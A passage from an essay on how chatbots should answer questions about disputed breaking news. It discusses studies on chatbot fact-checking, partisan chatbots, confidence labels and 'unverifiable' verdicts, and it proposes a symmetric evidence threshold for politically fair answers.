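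At ten on the first evening, the chatbot can still give the two accounts side by side, because the department and the mayor have each only made an announcement, whereas climate scientists had years of evidence. But that answer can become misleading before the dispute is settled. Suppose that at midnight a neighbour publishes a doorbell video in which the object looks like it has a barrel. The video wouldn't prove that the object was a pistol, but "the department says pistol, the mayor says phone" would now leave out the most important evidence available. The chatbot should then say that the new video favours the department's account.

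NPR's test with NewsGuard of how chatbots handle foreign propaganda makes the best case for firm verdicts on recent news. The chatbots debunked most of the false stories, and falsehoods went entirely unchallenged less often in their answers than on the first page of conventional search results. The AI summaries above search results left falsehoods unchallenged more often than either, though Google's debunked the stories most of the time while Microsoft Bing's mostly failed to. A cautious policy that stopped chatbots from ruling on such claims would have pushed users towards less reliable tools.

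When nobody can check a claim, a chatbot can also say where it came from. When asked how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT explained that the reported figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, and that nobody had publicly audited them. This tells the user much more than just calling the figures "unverified" would.

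NPR's result is still weak support for ruling on the pistol, because NewsGuard had already investigated every story. The test was also only in English. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that eleven AI tools repeated false claims favourable to China 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. The analysts attribute the gap to the sources and systems behind each language. Even a claim with a published correction is harder for a chatbot to reject when most pages in the user's language repeat it.

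### When verdicts mislead

Chatbots have made confident errors about breaking news, including Charlie Kirk's killing. Such errors do more harm when readers believe them, and readers might discount a verdict from a chatbot whose politics they oppose. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested whether they do, using a sample of 705 Americans.

The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-5.1 with live web search. One drew on left-leaning news outlets and was told to reflect left-wing principles, and the other was its right-wing counterpart. Both had to begin each answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cite professional fact-checkers where possible. A separate group of 356 people had rated which party each headline would help if true. The final set had 33 headlines for each combination of party and truth.

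Each participant rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, then asked a chatbot about each headline and rated their trust in it again. In the first study, 412 people used each of two chatbots for four headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one of the two. About 89% of liberals picked the left-wing chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-wing one. The table gives the average change in trust for the first study, then the second.

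| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96, −1.02 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

The chatbot's politics made little difference. When it correctly rejected a false headline, trust in the headline fell by about as much whether or not the participant shared its politics. In the first study only, when the chatbot confirmed a true headline that was far from the participant's own views, trust in the headline rose less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant.

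This is encouraging if chatbots are accurate, since a correction can reach people on both sides. But if their verdicts favor one side, readers on the other apparently won't discount them by much. The same would apply to any bias that neutrality training had moved into factual answers.

Wrong verdicts also changed trust, and calling a true headline false did two to four times as much damage as calling a false one true. This is another reason to train and test chatbots on true claims as well as false ones. The two chatbots were right on 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot, the study and whether the headline was true. Ordinary chatbots may do worse on fresh news, because these headlines were up to six months old and fact-checkers had already covered many.

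The figures have limits. He and colleagues measured trust in the headlines, which is close to belief but not identical, and they measured it straight after the conversation. No control group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so part of the change may come from being asked twice. The headlines that received wrong verdicts were also different from those that received correct ones, and probably harder. They cite a 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT's fact checks didn't significantly help people tell true headlines from false ones. That version of ChatGPT had no live web search, and participants saw only screenshots of its answers.

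An early error would matter less if readers later saw the correction. *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with simulated Twitter feeds, in which news outlets' retractions made participants' beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the outlet. That loss of trust gives publishers a reason to avoid making corrections.

Chatbot errors are also hard to correct because they usually sit in private conversations. Once new evidence comes out, the chatbot's next answer will probably be right, but people who got the wrong answer earlier will keep the error unless they ask again or see the news elsewhere. No published study appears to measure how many ask again. A developer could let users request a message when new evidence appears, which would suit answers that already name the evidence to wait for.

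### Whether readers notice stated doubt

A graded answer improves on a flat verdict only if people take in the grading. The largest recent experiment suggests they do, but only slightly. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), a team that included Meta staff, showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were wrong. In the wrong physics answer, for example, the chatbot multiplied force by mass instead of dividing.

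Most participants also saw a label, percentage or sentence indicating high or low confidence. High confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Participants rated correct answers higher than wrong ones by about the same amount, so they could barely tell the two apart, and a low-confidence label did little to make them more skeptical.

The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence, across right and wrong answers combined. A chatbot that overstates its confidence may therefore lose more trust later, though only among users who learn whether its answer was right.

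Part of the difficulty is that people interpret confidence differently. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked. In the experiment, participants initially trusted percentages less than simple labels. A reader told "60% confident: he had a pistol" might reasonably conclude that the story is mostly true, which makes no sense because the object either was a pistol or wasn't.

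Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." lowered people's confidence in a chatbot and their reliance on it. This helps when the chatbot is wrong, but it also makes people less likely to rely on correct answers. On the first evening of a news story, it seems better for the chatbot to leave out its guess and give the reason for its doubt. Readers can't mistake a statement such as "Neither video shows the object" for a verdict, and they can check it more easily than a probability such as "60%".

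Withholding a verdict isn't neutral either. In the study by He and colleagues, "Unverifiable" lowered trust in three of the four comparisons, so readers seem to treat it as a weaker form of "false". If a user asks whether the man had a pistol and the chatbot says only that this is unverified, the user will probably trust the department's account less, without learning that the mayor's account is also unverified. If the user had asked about a phone, the mayor's account would have lost trust instead. The chatbot should therefore say that both claims lack evidence, whichever one the user asked about.

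### The same standard for both sides

An answer policy is politically fair if it demands the same evidence for a verdict whichever side the verdict would help. This can be put more exactly. Suppose a correct verdict does an amount of good G, a wrong one does an amount of harm L, and withholding judgement does neither. If the chatbot thinks a claim is true with probability p, calling it true is worthwhile on average when:

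p > L / (G + L)

If a wrong verdict does as much harm as a correct one does good, the chatbot can give a verdict when it is more than 50% confident. If a wrong verdict does nine times as much harm, the chatbot should wait until it is 90% confident. People can reasonably disagree about how harmful errors are, and therefore about how cautious a chatbot should be. Fairness requires only that the chatbot use the same threshold for the pistol claim as for the phone claim, even if it then rejects more of one party's claims.

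A chatbot that must be 90% confident to report a pistol but only 70% confident to report a phone breaks this rule without stating an opinion. If the evidence makes a phone 80% likely, it reports a phone, but if the evidence makes a pistol 80% likely, it says that accounts differ.

A developer could define the standard by kinds of evidence instead of probabilities. For example, the chatbot could attribute a claim to the interested party that announced it, but would need stronger evidence, such as a clear photograph with a known origin, to state it as fact. The same standard would apply to the department, the mayor and the witnesses on each side. It should also cover how quickly the chatbot updates, so that it stops saying "accounts differ" as quickly when a photograph shows a pistol as when it shows a phone.

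A policy can treat the parties fairly and still be bad. A chatbot that accepted every police account until someone disproved it might treat Republican and Democratic governments alike over several years, but it would have repeated the false account of the Julio Sosa-Celis shooting for weeks. A chatbot that refused every question about shootings would also treat the parties alike, but it would not help anyone who wanted to know what the videos show.
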